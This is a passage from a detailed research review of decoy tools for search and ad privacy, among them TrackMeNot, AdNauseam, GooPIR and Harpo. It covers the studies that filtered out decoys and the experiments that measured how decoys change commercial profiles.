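When half the logged queries are decoys, the user looks exactly average. When only 20% are decoys, the adversary can see that subjects D and E are still above the population's level. The method never adds decoys to a subject that is already above average, so every query about D and E must be real. Dividing their shares of the log by 0.8 gives the user's true shares, 30% and 20%. These are the two interests that set this user apart. The adversary needs the decoy rate to do this division, but Balsa argues that anyone can estimate it from the total number of queries and the tool's default settings.

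When half the queries are decoys, the adversary learns less, because many different people could produce the same average-looking log. The adversary can still rule out some profiles, because no subject can make up more than twice its observed share of the real queries, and if the user sends only the minimum number of decoys needed, at least one subject has received none. Balsa maps the profiles that remain possible and concludes that the protection is still not strong, particularly against an adversary who also knows which profiles are common.

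Rebollo Monedero and Forné Muñoz disagree with Balsa mostly about the adversary. They measure the risk from someone who takes the apparent profile at face value, while Balsa assumes someone who knows that the decoys are there and how the tool chooses them. Balsa also objects that the divergence measure gives a person with perfectly average interests perfect privacy without any tool. That is odd for a definition of privacy, but it makes sense for a measure of how much someone stands out. A program scanning millions of logs for unusual ones will pass over an average-looking log, whatever its owner really searches for, unless the program can also detect the tool.

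Balsa found the same assumption behind all the search decoy tools examined in the thesis. One of them, PRAW, tries to make the apparent profile as different as possible from the real one. Its developers reported how different the two usually are for a given number of decoys. An adversary who estimates that number can therefore tell roughly how far apart the two profiles are, and rule out any profile nearer or farther than that from the apparent one.

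Researchers still propose such tools. *DNS Query Forgery* (2025) applies the idea to the lookups that phone apps make whenever they contact a server. It compares decoys chosen to minimise divergence with decoys chosen uniformly at random and decoys from a generator modelled on TrackMeNot. Low divergence in such a test is good evidence that decoys work against an adversary who treats all the traffic as real, but weak evidence that they work against one who filters them out first.

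### Why a partial imitation fails

One feature the designer missed can expose otherwise realistic decoys, because likelihood ratios multiply. If the decoys match real queries perfectly on nine features, each of the nine contributes a ratio of 1, so a ratio of 45 on the tenth feature makes the combined ratio 45. The designer therefore has to match real queries on every feature an adversary might check.

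Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov (2013), in *The Parrot is Dead*, found this in programs that evade internet censorship by disguising forbidden traffic as ordinary traffic. One of these programs, SkypeMorph, makes a connection to the Tor network look like a Skype video call. It copies the packet sizes of a real call but leaves out the separate control connection that always accompanies one. A censor with only a Wi-Fi access point could recognise the fake from a single session.

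Adding an imitation control connection would not have solved the problem, because in a real call the two connections react to each other. A disguise must also respond to errors as one particular version of the genuine program would, including that version's bugs. StegoTorus, another of the programs, imitated a web server but matched no existing one. Real censors use such details. According to Houmansadr and colleagues, Iran detected and blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks in 2011 because a number used to set up Tor's encryption differed from the one that ordinary web traffic used.

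Search decoys have similar gaps. Balsa notes that if a user sometimes accepts the search engine's autocomplete suggestions and the decoy tool never does, every autocompleted query is real. A site that records mouse movements can look for queries that arrive without any. A company whose trackers sit on other websites can check whether the user later read anything about the query's subject.

A censor judges a whole connection, so one reliable mismatch is enough, but somebody filtering a search log needs a mismatch that affects many queries. If the nurse accepts autocomplete suggestions for 5% of her searches, that clue identifies those searches as real and leaves the rest almost as well hidden as before.

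### Where filtering gets difficult

Houmansadr and colleagues recommend running the real program instead of imitating it, for example by hiding data inside a real Skype call. For searches, the equivalent is to send queries that real people wrote. *X-Search* (2018) describes a relay between users and the search engine. According to Balsa, the relay draws its decoys from earlier users' queries. In tests on real search queries, it protected users from re-identification better than Tor or PEAS, an earlier system that also passes queries through a third party.

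Copied queries have human spelling and phrasing, which removes many of the clues that would mark them as decoys. They can still be wrong for the person sending them, as when a nurse in Leeds appears to want a dentist in Bristol. Some of the protection also comes from the relay, because a search company that cannot tell whose queries are whose has no personal log to subtract decoys from. The nurse can't get that protection by installing a program on her own computer.

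In principle, she could copy one stranger's entire search history, in order. Her log would then look like two people sharing a computer, and nothing in it would show which of them she was. But an adversary who already knew that she worked on a children's ward would know which searches were hers.

Cancelling becomes unreliable if the adversary doesn't know what the decoys are about. When 90% of the log is decoys, any error in *u* is multiplied by nine in the estimate. Suppose none of the nurse's real searches are about the cello, but 4% of her tool's decoys are and the company assumes 1%. The company will conclude that 27% of her real searches are about the cello, and collecting more data will make it more confident in the mistake. An error in *r* distorts the estimate less. If the company thinks 80% of the original log is decoys when 90% is, it estimates her interest at about 16% instead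 of 30%, still far above the 1% in the decoys.

An adversary may not be this ignorant. Houssiau and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the tool, following a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. Anyone can install a public tool and record what it sends. Decoys would be harder to cancel out if the tool chose a secret mix of subjects for each user, but a search company with a log from before the nurse installed it could compare the two periods.

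Cancelling also fails when the history is short. In a log of 100 queries, ten of them real, the decoys would have to produce four cello queries by chance to match the nurse's interest. That is unlikely for any one subject, but if the decoys cover a hundred subjects equally, about one of them will reach four by luck. A false birth year in a forum profile is an extreme case, because the adversary has only a single item and no known rate of lying to subtract. Sorting depends less on the length of the history. *Web search query privacy* (2014) reports that a search engine with only a short record of a user's queries could break TrackMeNot's protection with standard machine-learning software.

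Finally, the adversary may not try to filter out decoys. Balsa observes that when few people use them, a search company can treat them as background noise and profile everyone in the same way. Because so few people use decoys, the nurse is conspicuous to anyone looking for decoy users, but the company also has little reason to build a filter. Her decoys would then succeed in making her profile wrong, and she would have to live with the consequences. When TrackMeNot's creators introduced the tool, they reported that users worried about decoy searches for terms such as "HIV" or "bomb". But if the decoys leave out such terms, any sensitive search in the log must be the user's own.

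## Decoy searches: tests of TrackMeNot and similar tools

Several research groups have tried to filter decoys out of search logs, most often decoys generated by TrackMeNot. They assume the adversary is the search company or anyone who obtains its logs. The adversary already knows which account made the searches and wants to identify the ones the person typed or infer the person's interests.

TrackMeNot appeared in August 2006, the same month the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users. AOL had replaced the users' names with numbers, but the *New York Times* identified at least one user from her searches alone. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Obfuscate* mentions another motive for building the tool, a US Department of Justice request for Google's search logs.

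### How TrackMeNot makes its searches

The first version paired random words from a fixed list. Zimmer (2006), in *trackmenot firefox extension obfuscates your search history*, reproduced part of a log in which the tool had searched for "followups heartbeat" and "toasts deckles". Its makers, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, later replaced the list. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) describe a version that takes its queries from the web, and Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, worked through the source code. The newer version repeats a cycle:

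1. It fills a list with phrases from news feeds, and tops the list up from a built-in file if the feeds supply too few.
2. It picks a query from the list at random and sometimes alters it, for example by keeping only the longest word or adding quotation marks.
3. It sends the query with the same technical headers that the user's browser attaches to real searches.
4. When the results arrive, it sometimes waits and then follows one of the links, avoiding ads so that advertisers don't pay for false clicks.
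5. It takes a keyword from the results page and puts it on the list in place of an existing query.
6. It waits and starts again. The user sets the average rate, from ten searches a minute to one an hour, and the tool varies the exact moment at random.

The tool also has an optional burst mode, which responds to a real search by sending a batch of decoys. Some of these are variations on a single phrase, to imitate people who rephrase a search several times in a row.

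The tool also collects keywords from the results of the user's own searches, so its decoys drift towards the user's interests. That should make any one real search harder to pick out. But Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that it may also reinforce the topics the user wants to hide. After months of cello searches, the nurse's copy of TrackMeNot would be sending decoys about cellos. The search company would struggle to tell which of the cello searches she had typed, but it could easily tell that she plays. Houssiau and colleagues proved that such tools in general face this trade-off between hiding a query and hiding its subject.

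### Schneier's criticism and the makers' reply

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised TrackMeNot within days of its release, arguing in a blog post of the same name that a computer could easily ignore its searches. The program sent a random pair of words from a vocabulary of 1,673 to one of four search engines exactly every twelve seconds. The log that Zimmer published shows two queries three seconds apart, so the interval may have been adjustable. Schneier guessed that real people use more than two words, search at irregular times and prefer one search engine. The tool also wasted about 60 megabytes of bandwidth in an eight-hour day.

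The Electronic Frontier Foundation called TrackMeNot "wholly ineffective at serving its stated purpose" and referred readers to Schneier's assessment. Both were judging the first version. Schneier suggested random timing, keywords from pages the user visits, and searches in the form the user tends to type. Later versions followed some of this advice. They vary the timing, take words from results pages and let users restrict the tool to the search engines they use.

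Schneier also objected that some decoys were worse than anything the user was likely to search for, because the vocabulary included words such as "letterbomb" and "rapist". Peddinti and Saxena report the makers' reply that users can control the decoys' subjects by choosing the news feeds. But any alarming search that remains is then clearly the user's own.

Schneier's remaining objection, that the tool doesn't hide anything, applies to every later version too. A government that wants to know who has searched for "al Qaeda recruitment centers" can look for that phrase, even if the same log contains ten thousand other searches. Decoys also cannot hide a name or telephone number that somebody types into a search box. At most they can give the person some deniability, and only if the tool might plausibly have sent the same words.

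TrackMeNot's makers have defended it partly as a protest, an imperfect way for people who want reform to take some control now. According to IAPP (2009), a publication for privacy professionals, Nissenbaum thought it was unwarranted to call the tool subversive. Houssiau and colleagues reject the protest defence because the tool's website promises users that accurate profiling will become significantly harder, which researchers can test.

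### Training a filter on the user's past searches

Peddinti and Saxena replayed searches from 60 AOL users with varied search habits. They treated the first two months of each user's log as the history a search company would already hold when the user installed TrackMeNot. They then sent the third month's searches to Google from a browser with its own copy of TrackMeNot, so that the tool could react to them, and recorded the mixture of real searches and decoys. Their later paper, *Web search query privacy*, extended this work.

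They then trained several standard classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. The examples of real searches came from the person's own history. To get examples of decoys, the researchers ran a separate copy of TrackMeNot for a week and collected 42,334 queries. Any search company could do the same. The classifiers used only the words in each query. In a trial on two users, adding the date and time made the results worse.

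On average, the classifiers recognised 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. They recognised every real search for at least two users, but fewer than 10% for some others. People with more searches in their history were generally easier to filter. For users with ten or fewer searches in three months, even the best classifier recognised only about 12% of the real ones.

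Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It says that about six users had more than 80% of their searches recognised, but it also reports an average of almost 100% for two groups of five users, one that searched only at weekends and one that searched all week. Peddinti and Saxena attribute the weekend result to timing, since any weekday search in such a log must be a decoy, but their classifiers had no timing information. Excluding these two groups lowers the overall average from 49% to about 39%. The breakdown by group also implies that the classifiers mistook about 0.08% of decoys for real searches, not 0.02%.

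Even 0.02% can matter when there are many decoys. In a separate test, the researchers simulated one user with the tool set to different speeds. Their best classifier recognised 56.25% of this person's searches at every speed, and they concluded that sending decoys faster may not help. That is true of recall, the share of real searches the classifier finds, but probably not of precision, the share of searches it labels real that are real. A browser left open for a month at ten decoys a minute sends about 430,000, and at the measured error rate of 0.06% the classifier would label about 260 of them as real. If the user made 16 searches that month (56.25% is 9 out of 16), the company would have 9 real searches mixed with 260 decoys. At 30 decoys an hour the classifier labelled no decoys as real, so the company would have only real searches.

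The attack also depended on having the target's own search history. Classifiers trained on one user's past searches recognised none of the real searches of three other users. So someone who had run TrackMeNot since opening their account would be much safer from this method than someone who, like the nurse and most people who come to worry about privacy, installed it after years of searching.

The researchers assumed that the search company only watches. A company that also altered its results pages could probably detect decoys better, because TrackMeNot copies words from those pages. The company could put a rare word on a results page and treat any later query containing it as a likely decoy.

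### Sorting by meaning, without any history

Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, tried to separate real searches from decoys in a log without knowing anything about its owner. People tend to make several searches on one subject in a short time, while TrackMeNot picks each decoy at random from a list of 100 to 200, so consecutive decoys are usually unrelated. The researchers ran the tool on three people's computers for at least three days. They scored how closely related each query was to every other, using a program that had learned from Wikipedia which words occur in similar contexts. They then grouped related queries and labelled the largest group as real.

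| Queries in the log | Real queries among them | Largest group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 34 | 5 real, 0 decoys | 100% | 14.7% |
| 131 | 40 | 10 real, 0 decoys | 100% | 25.0% |
| 305 | 69 | 13 real, 2 decoys | 86.7% | 18.8% |
| 600 | 60 | 4 real, 9 decoys | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The second column is calculated from the recall figures. The 12.5% precision in the last row does not match the group described beside it, since 4 real queries out of 13 is 31%. If 12.5% is right, the method did little better in the longest log than picking queries at random, which would be right 10% of the time.

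The groups are tiny, and three people are too few to show how often the method would work. Al-Rfou and colleagues concede that TrackMeNot protects a user over long periods, because a long log contains enough decoys to form groups of their own. But a search company knows when each query arrived, so it can split a long log into single days. In the two shortest logs, each covering one day, every query in the largest group was real. The method finds only the subject the person searched for most, but that may be all an advertiser wants.

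Peddinti and Saxena had also tried grouping queries without labelled examples. Their programs compared words rather than meanings, and for every user they put the real searches in the same group as the decoys. That is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### Filtering the logs of heavy users

The 2010 experiment included only 60 people, many of whom rarely searched. To address this weakness, Petit and colleagues (2016), in *SimAttack*, chose very active AOL users, who had each made at least 500 searches in three months. For the TrackMeNot test, they took 100 of these users, used two-thirds of each person's searches as the history, and mixed that person's remaining searches with 14,880 decoys, enough for a month at 60 an hour, eight hours a day. About 1% to 7% of each person's resulting log was real, depending on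 how active the person was.

The attack compares each new query with the person's past searches. It scores each pair of queries by doubling the number of words they share and dividing by the total number of words in both. If the nurse once searched for "cello strings Leeds", a new search for "cello strings" scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. It then combines the scores for all her past searches into one number between 0 and 1, giving most weight to the closest matches, and treats the query as real if that number exceeds a threshold.

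With a threshold of 0.5, the attack recovered 36.8% of the real searches (recall), and 62.4% of the queries it picked were real (precision). An adversary who also knows which news feeds the tool uses can generate decoys and check whether each query looks more like those or more like the person's past searches. That raised recall to 45.3% and precision to 87.1%. The feeds are easy to find out when users leave the tool on its default settings.

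The researchers also ran the kind of classifier that Peddinti and Saxena used on the same data. Judging by its scores, it again found about half of the real searches, but only 29.8% of the queries it picked were real. This supports the suspicion that the earlier method is less reliable than it looks when decoys are numerous. *SimAttack* shows the same effect directly, since sending fewer decoys left its recall unchanged but raised its precision to almost 100% at one decoy an hour.

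Users such as the nurse can therefore get some protection by sending more decoys, which are harder to filter out in large numbers, but the added volume makes their accounts easier to flag. Peddinti and Saxena found that most AOL users made fewer than 100 searches in three months, or about one a day. At ten decoys an hour, TrackMeNot adds 80 searches in an eight-hour day, and at 60 an hour it adds 480. People probably search more now than in 2006, but an account that goes from a few searches a day to hundreds still stands out from other accounts and from its own past, whatever the decoys contain.

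The attack misses searches unlike anything the person has looked for before. When Petit and colleagues used the same comparison to work out which of 100 people had sent an anonymous query, about three-quarters of the queries they failed to trace contained no word from the person's past searches. The attack would probably miss the nurse's first search for a divorce lawyer, but it would find her searches for cello strings, and a profile consists mostly of lasting interests such as the cello. An ex-husband's solicitor who had obtained the log could also find the divorce search by looking for the word "divorce".

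#### GooPIR

GooPIR sends its decoys in the same query as the real search. It builds false queries, three by default, by replacing each real word with others that people use about equally often. It joins these to the real query with "OR", sends the whole string to Google, and discards results that don't match the real words. The makers reasoned that a search engine that knows nothing about the user can only guess which part is real, so with three decoys it would be right a quarter of the time.

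Petit and colleagues gave the search engine the user's history and picked whichever part resembled it most.

| False queries added | Right by guessing | Real query found | Wrong query picked | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.2% | about 8% | about 31% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 50.6% | about 29% | about 20% |

With one decoy, the attack found the real query 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but that rate includes cases where it made no decision because neither query resembled the user's past searches. When it did decide, it was right about 88% of the time with one decoy and 63% with seven. An adversary with only 5% of the user's history did much worse, finding 19.3% of the real queries behind seven decoys.

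#### Decoys combined with anonymity

Decoys worked better when the search company couldn't see who was searching. Petit and colleagues tested an anonymising service such as Tor. With the service alone, an attack traced 36.7% of queries to the right person among 100, and 42.9% of its matches were correct. Adding TrackMeNot lowered these figures to 20.5% and 40.7%. An adversary who also knew TrackMeNot's news feeds found 35.4% of the real queries, but only 14.7% of the matches were correct. They call this protection satisfactory if the user sends enough decoys.

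This is the best result for decoys in *SimAttack*. The adversary had an easy task because it had to choose among only 100 people and had a history for each. When *SimAttack* tested the anonymising service alone with 15,000 people, the attack traced 11.9% of queries. The paper didn't test decoys with that many people.

### How far to trust the percentages

The studies used different users, numbers of decoys and versions of TrackMeNot, so the difference between 49% and 37% is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Wei and colleagues built OB-WSPES (2021) to deal with this problem. According to Firc and colleagues, it lets researchers compare how well different decoy schemes resist modern attacks.

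The age of the data matters more. Peddinti and Saxena, like Petit and colleagues, took real searches from 2006 but decoys from the news of their own day, which for Petit and colleagues meant headlines from autumn 2014. A headline word that hardly anybody searched for in 2006 gives a decoy away in the experiment, but in a real log from 2014 the user might well have searched for it too. Petit and colleagues checked for this and found that 85.6% of the words in their decoys also appear somewhere in the AOL logs, but a word can occur once among 21 million queries and still be a good sign of a decoy. The experiments may therefore somewhat overstate how well the attacks work.

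Other features of the experiments favoured the decoys. The researchers used general-purpose classifiers with default settings and two months of search history, while a search company could have years. They ignored clicks, autocomplete and other signs of a person at the keyboard. Al-Rfou and colleagues avoided the problem of old data by logging live searches, but only from three people.

### A search engine that took the decoys at face value

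The main evidence in favour of search decoys comes from studies that did not try to filter them out. Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011), two of whom helped to develop TrackMeNot, report that it gets past search engines' bot detection and obscures a user's interests. Getting past bot detection keeps the user from facing CAPTCHAs or a ban, but it doesn't show that the search company would fail to recognise decoys if it looked for them, because bot detection only decides whether to answer a request.

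Firc and colleagues tested decoy searches against real profiles on Seznam.cz, a Czech search engine that shows users the interests it has assigned to them, updates them daily and does not restrict automated searches. The researchers opened accounts with identical details and had software search from each for eight hours a day over ten days. Every account made 30 scripted searches a day about sport, technology and travel. One account also sent 90 decoys a day, each made of one to three random words from Czech, English, French and Spanish dictionaries.

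The interests that Seznam assigned to this account differed significantly from those of the account without decoys. The search results differed too, but only modestly. In three further experiments the interests again shifted while the results showed no significant change:

- Decoys in Czech alone changed the profile more than decoys in eight languages. The researchers suggest that Seznam's profiling concentrates on Czech content, so it may have paid little attention to the foreign words.
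- Seven decoys for each real search changed the profile more than one did.
- When an account began sending decoys after five days of ordinary searching, its existing profile changed as well.

So a person can alter a commercial profile with a crude tool and still get useful search results. The decoys were not much subtler than the random word pairs that Schneier ridiculed in 2006. They worked because Seznam apparently did not filter them out, which the researchers say they assumed. The researchers list several signs that a search company could use to detect the decoys, including unrelated subjects, sudden changes of language and the absence of clicks.

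The change's effect on privacy is less certain. Firc and colleagues measured it mainly by overlap, dividing the number of interests on both accounts' lists by the number on at least one. Suppose the ordinary account's list contains sport, technology and travel, and the other account's list contains those three plus nine false ones. The overlap is 3 out of 12, or 25%, yet the second list still includes every true interest. A travel company targeting its ads by interest would reach both accounts. Overlap would also fall if the true interests disappeared, which would be much better for the user, so a low overlap doesn't show which of the two happened.

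Each condition also seems to have used just one account, and the researchers compared the accounts day by day. Each day's profile builds on the previous day's, so ten daily comparisons are much weaker evidence than ten separate accounts would be. Firc and colleagues expect similar effects on Google and Bing but tested neither.

### Why the findings differ

The attack studies tested whether someone who wants the real searches can recover them, while the Seznam experiment tested what an automatic system displays when nobody is trying to. Both results can therefore be right, even about the same log. TrackMeNot could fill the nurse's advertising profile with false interests, and the search company, or a court that ordered it to hand over her log, could still recover a third to a half of her real searches by comparing the log with her older searches.

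If the nurse dislikes seeing ads for cello strings, the Seznam result is the relevant one, since a search company has little reason to build a filter for the few people who use decoys. The attack studies are closer to her situation if she fears an investigation, because an investigator who has her log will examine it more carefully than an advertising system would and may already know what to search for. This kind of worry, over the Justice Department's request and the AOL release, prompted TrackMeNot.

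None of these tests used a language model as the filter, but the weaknesses of the older filters suggest that one would do better. *SimAttack* relies on shared words, so it finds no connection between "cello strings" and "rosin for a bow" and would probably discard the nurse's search for rosin as a decoy. A language model can link the two as things the same person might want. It could also flag "followups heartbeat" as nonsense, or a headline fragment about a foreign election as an odd search for this user, and classify a run of queries about one subject as probably a person refining a question. It would not need thousands of labelled examples first.

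An attack that uses a language model might still fail on the searches that older attacks missed, because the model has no more evidence than a simple program when a person searches for something entirely new. Decoy designers can also use language models.

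## Decoy clicks and browsing: effects on advertising profiles

A search company sees every query it receives. In advertising, many companies each see part of what a person does online, including the sites that show ads, the networks that place them, the advertisers, and the data brokers that combine records from many sites. Howe and Nissenbaum stress this difference in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* (2017), which describes AdNauseam, the decoy tool they built with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv after TrackMeNot. AdNauseam clicks the ads it hides, which is meant to make the record of clicks useless as a guide to the user's interests. The adversaries in this research are ad networks and data brokers running automated systems, and none of the studies used a language model.

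### How AdNauseam works

AdNauseam is a browser extension that takes its blocking code from uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker. On each page it goes through the same steps:

1. It blocks invisible trackers, as other blockers do.
2. It lets visible ads load, then hides them from the user.
3. It saves each ad's link and the page where it appeared in a "vault", where users can see what advertisers have been showing them.
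4. It decides at random whether to click each ad. The user sets the probability, from 0 to 100%.
5. To click, it requests the ad's link in the background, with the same technical headers that the browser would send.

By default, the tool does not hide or click ads on sites that have committed to honouring Do Not Track, a browser signal that the user does not want to be tracked.

AdNauseam doesn't run code that comes back after a click, because ads sometimes carry malware. Howe and Nissenbaum found that this can keep a click from being counted, because some ad systems respond with a small program that must run to make the real request for the ad's page. AdNauseam's makers tried opening the links in isolated, invisible tabs, but had not found a version that was safe enough.

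### Why clicking everything stands out

People seldom click ads, which Dave, Guha and Zhang call a rare event in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012). Freezenet's *Week 4 Results of the Google Ads Campaign (Final)* gives figures for one small advertiser. Its ads appeared 23,676 times and drew 705 clicks (3.0%) on one day, and appeared 890 times and drew 12 clicks (1.3%) on another. Rates vary a lot between campaigns, so 3% is only a rough guide.

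Suppose the pages that the nurse visits carry 50 ads a day, or 1,500 a month. At a 3% click rate, an ordinary reader would click 45 of them, while AdNauseam, set to click everything, would click all 1,500. The network wouldn't need a month to notice, because AdNauseam would click 20 ads in a row every day. Even a shopper who clicked one ad in three would do that only about once in 3.5 billion tries, if each click is independent.

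If the nurse moves the slider down to 3%, her click rate looks normal. Howe and Nissenbaum expect a lower rate to be harder to detect, though they admit that this needs evidence. The advertiser may still notice a visitor who requests its page, runs none of the code and looks at nothing else. But Dave and colleagues explain that ad networks generally can't follow people past the click, advertisers can follow them only on their own sites, and financial and legal worries keep the two from sharing what they know. A modest number of decoy clicks could therefore go undetected by the network even if the advertiser could tell that the visits were fake.

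### What the makers tested

Howe and Nissenbaum loaded 15 to 85 popular websites, depending on the test, with AdNauseam, with three other blocking tools and with no blocker. AdNauseam contacted fewer outside companies, loaded pages faster and used memory more efficiently than Adblock Plus or an unprotected browser. It did worse than uBlock Origin because it has to let ads load before it can click them. An ad request normally reveals the page the reader is on, so when the nurse visits a cello forum with AdNauseam running, ad networks can learn of a visit that uBlock Origin would have hidden.

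These measurements concern blocking. AdNauseam's makers assessed its decoy clicks by reasoning through the possible cases, not by experiment. A user who hides all ads never clicks one, so there are no genuine clicks for a network to find. The same is true under the default settings, where the only visible ads are on sites that promise not to track. Genuine clicks need hiding only if the user chooses to see ads from sites that do track. If AdNauseam then clicks often enough to be noticed, a network can discard all the user's clicks, which protects the user about as well as a blocker would. If it clicks rarely enough to pass unnoticed, its value depends on whether the decoys look genuine and whether they change the profile. Howe and Nissenbaum left both questions to future work.

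For most users, then, the clicks fill an empty record with false entries and conceal nothing that hiding the ads hadn't already concealed. But in their press release for version 3.0, the makers promised that fake visits would make tracking "futile" (AdNauseam, 2016).

The false entries may also partly reflect the user's real interests. AdNauseam can click only the ads that networks show, and networks choose those ads partly from the profile they already hold. If four in ten of the nurse's ads are for musical instruments, about four in ten of her decoy clicks will be too. Howe and Nissenbaum did not measure this effect, but it resembles the way TrackMeNot's searches drift towards the user's own interests.

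### Removal from Chrome

The AdNauseam project distributed more than 50,000 copies of its extension in about six months, most through Google's store for Chrome extensions. In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the store. It also blocked manual installation and updates, which locked people out of the ads they had saved. According to Howe and Nissenbaum, Google first cited a rule that an extension must have a single clear purpose, then said one extension should not both block and hide ads. The makers replied that most blockers do both and that Google had not banned them. They also pointed out that AdNauseam opposes Google's main business.

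The ban cut AdNauseam off from Chrome, which had supplied most of its users, so anyone still running it belongs to a smaller crowd. Chrome has since also stopped supporting uBlock Origin, the software AdNauseam is built on. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150 would delete the last setting that let people keep using uBlock Origin.

### The 2021 test

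Google could ban the extension from its store, but it might still have been counting the clicks it made in other browsers. To find out, Nissenbaum and Lee McGuigan, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, opened one Google account to buy ads and another to earn money from ads on a test website, then let AdNauseam click. People operated some of the browsers and software operated four others, one of which clicked more than 900 ads in a week. Google accepted clicks from the browsers that people operated and from three of the automated ones, and it eventually paid the website's account $100. McGuigan described the experiment in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2021.

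InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google's Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes McGuigan's conclusion that Google's defences "were not sensitive to the sort of clicking behavior typical of AdNauseam use". Input reported that a Google spokeswoman, Leslie Pitterson, said the company filters out the "vast majority" of such activity and that a small experiment could not represent its systems. Both statements could be true, because a handful of browsers may slip past filters that catch most of the fake clicks on the network.

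The payment shows that Google's billing system counted many of the decoy clicks as real. In 2017 Howe and Nissenbaum had asked for evidence that decoy clicks register and that they change the resulting profile, but the experiment provided evidence only that they register. It didn't examine what interests Google assigned to the users, or whether Google had marked their browsers as unusual.

Google shows people some of their profile on a page called Ad Settings. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) presented a program that runs automated browsers to test how behaviour affects that page. Researchers could already have used this method to test whether AdNauseam obscures a user's profile, which is the claim that matters to the user, by installing it in half of the browsers.

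### What happens to rejected clicks

Google explains in *Prevent invalid clicks and impressions*, a help page for website owners, that automated filters and human reviewers examine all ad clicks, and that advertisers don't pay for the invalid ones. Rejecting a click this way is a billing decision. Dave and colleagues report that the person clicking sees nothing unusual, because the network still forwards the browser to the advertiser's site. The networks don't reveal which clicks they discounted, even to advertisers, so an AdNauseam user can't tell whether the decoy clicks are being counted.

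Google also keeps some record of the clicks it rejects. It warns website owners that it doesn't completely ignore filtered clicks on their own ads, and that it may disable the account of anyone who seems to be inflating their earnings. Google does not explain on that page how a rejected click affects the profile of the person who made it. If Google drops the click from the profile too, the decoy achieves nothing, but if it keeps the click, the decoy may make the profile less accurate even though no advertiser paid for the click. Google could also use a run of rejected clicks to flag the browser.

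Such filters make mistakes. In 2012 Dave and colleagues found seven click-fraud schemes that major ad networks were failing to block. More recently, Adalytics, which investigates how ads are placed, found that one ad-verification company labelled visits by bots as human 17% of the time, even though these bots openly identify themselves as bots. Filters like these would plausibly also miss a real person's browser that clicks a little too often.

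### Harpo: learning which pages to visit

In *HARPO*, Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2021) measured profiles directly. They built a browser extension, Harpo, that visits decoy pages in hidden tabs and doesn't click ads. It learns by trial and error which pages distort a profile most. They assume that the tracking company sees every page a browser visits, but doesn't know who the person is and has no record from before the decoys began.

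Harpo converts the text of the last 20 pages into lists of numbers that represent their subjects. It uses these lists to choose one of 193 kinds of product page, then picks a random page of that kind. During training, each choice earns a reward equal to the extra distortion it causes. Some versions subtract a penalty for visiting the same page repeatedly. Over many rounds, the program comes to favour the choices that earn the highest rewards.

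The researchers measured distortion in the interests that Oracle, a large data broker, assigned to people, such as "travel-europe" or "health-dementia", and in the bids advertisers made for ad space as a page loaded. Oracle let people look up their assigned interests, and on some sites the browser can see the bids, which show how much each advertiser thinks the visitor is worth.

Oracle took about two days to update a profile, far too slow for Harpo to learn by trial and error. The researchers gave Oracle 10,000 short artificial browsing histories, recorded the interests it assigned, and trained stand-in models to predict them. The 20 best models correctly predicted 96.6% of the interests Oracle had assigned and wrongly predicted 3.9% of those it hadn't. The researchers trained Harpo on these models, then tested it against the real Oracle profile and real bidders with 100 artificial histories,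 each containing 100 pages, about eight of which were decoys. They also tested it with the histories of 100 people from the AOL logs.

| Decoys | False interests, as a share of those assigned | Interests added or removed | Average bid, compared with no decoys | False interests, AOL histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ad links (imitating AdNauseam) | 12.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 times | 5.5% |
| Track THIS pages | 32.7% | 2.8 | 0.9 times | 13.0% |
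| Random product pages | 33.1% | 3.2 | 1.7 times | 24.2% |
| Harpo | 43.2% | 5.2 | 6.3 times | 45.1% |

Track THIS, a tool from Firefox maker Mozilla, has users pick one of four false characters, such as "Filthy Rich" or "Doomsday", and opens 100 tabs to match, according to Gizmodo's *Mozilla Has a New Tool for Tricking Advertisers*. Zhang and colleagues drew decoys at random from its pages rather than opening them all at once. They also imitated AdNauseam by choosing from 2,000 ad links, because the real tool clicks whatever ads are on the page and they needed to control the number of decoys. The first row therefore shows the effect of a few random ad visits and is weak evidence about a browser that clicks every ad.

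Decoy browsing can change a commercial profile, and a few well-chosen pages do more than random ones. On the artificial histories, though, random product pages produced a share of false interests three-quarters as large as Harpo's. Learning which pages to visit mattered more for the bids and for the AOL histories. That learning carried over imperfectly from one system to another. When Harpo was trained to distort the interests Oracle assigned and then tested on bidders, it only doubled the bids.

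Most of the true interests remained. Harpo made 5.2 changes to an average profile, adding 3.9 interests and removing 1.3. By a rough estimate from these averages, a profile grew from six and a half interests to about nine, of which five were true. About four in five of the original interests were still there, so an advertiser looking for cellists would probably still reach the nurse.

The sixfold rise in bids is the best evidence that companies acted on the decoys, because they were bidding their own money. Zhang and colleagues treat the rise as a gain in privacy, reasoning that a bid that doesn't match the user's interests shows that the bidder has misjudged the user. But someone who appears to be shopping for many expensive things also becomes a more attractive target and may see more ads.

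False interests can be unwelcome for other reasons. The nurse, for example, might not want a data broker to list dementia among her interests. When the researchers told Harpo to leave five interests alone, the average number of changes to those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12, while the others changed as much as before. But as with TrackMeNot's alarming searches, a sensitive interest that the tool never fakes is more likely to be real when it appears.

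#### Can a tracker detect the decoys?

Zhang and colleagues measured how conspicuous each tool was by training a classifier to distinguish browsing histories with decoys from those without. They made ad links 5% of the pages in the ordinary histories so that a single ad visit would not identify a decoy user. They varied the share of decoys from 5% to 20%.

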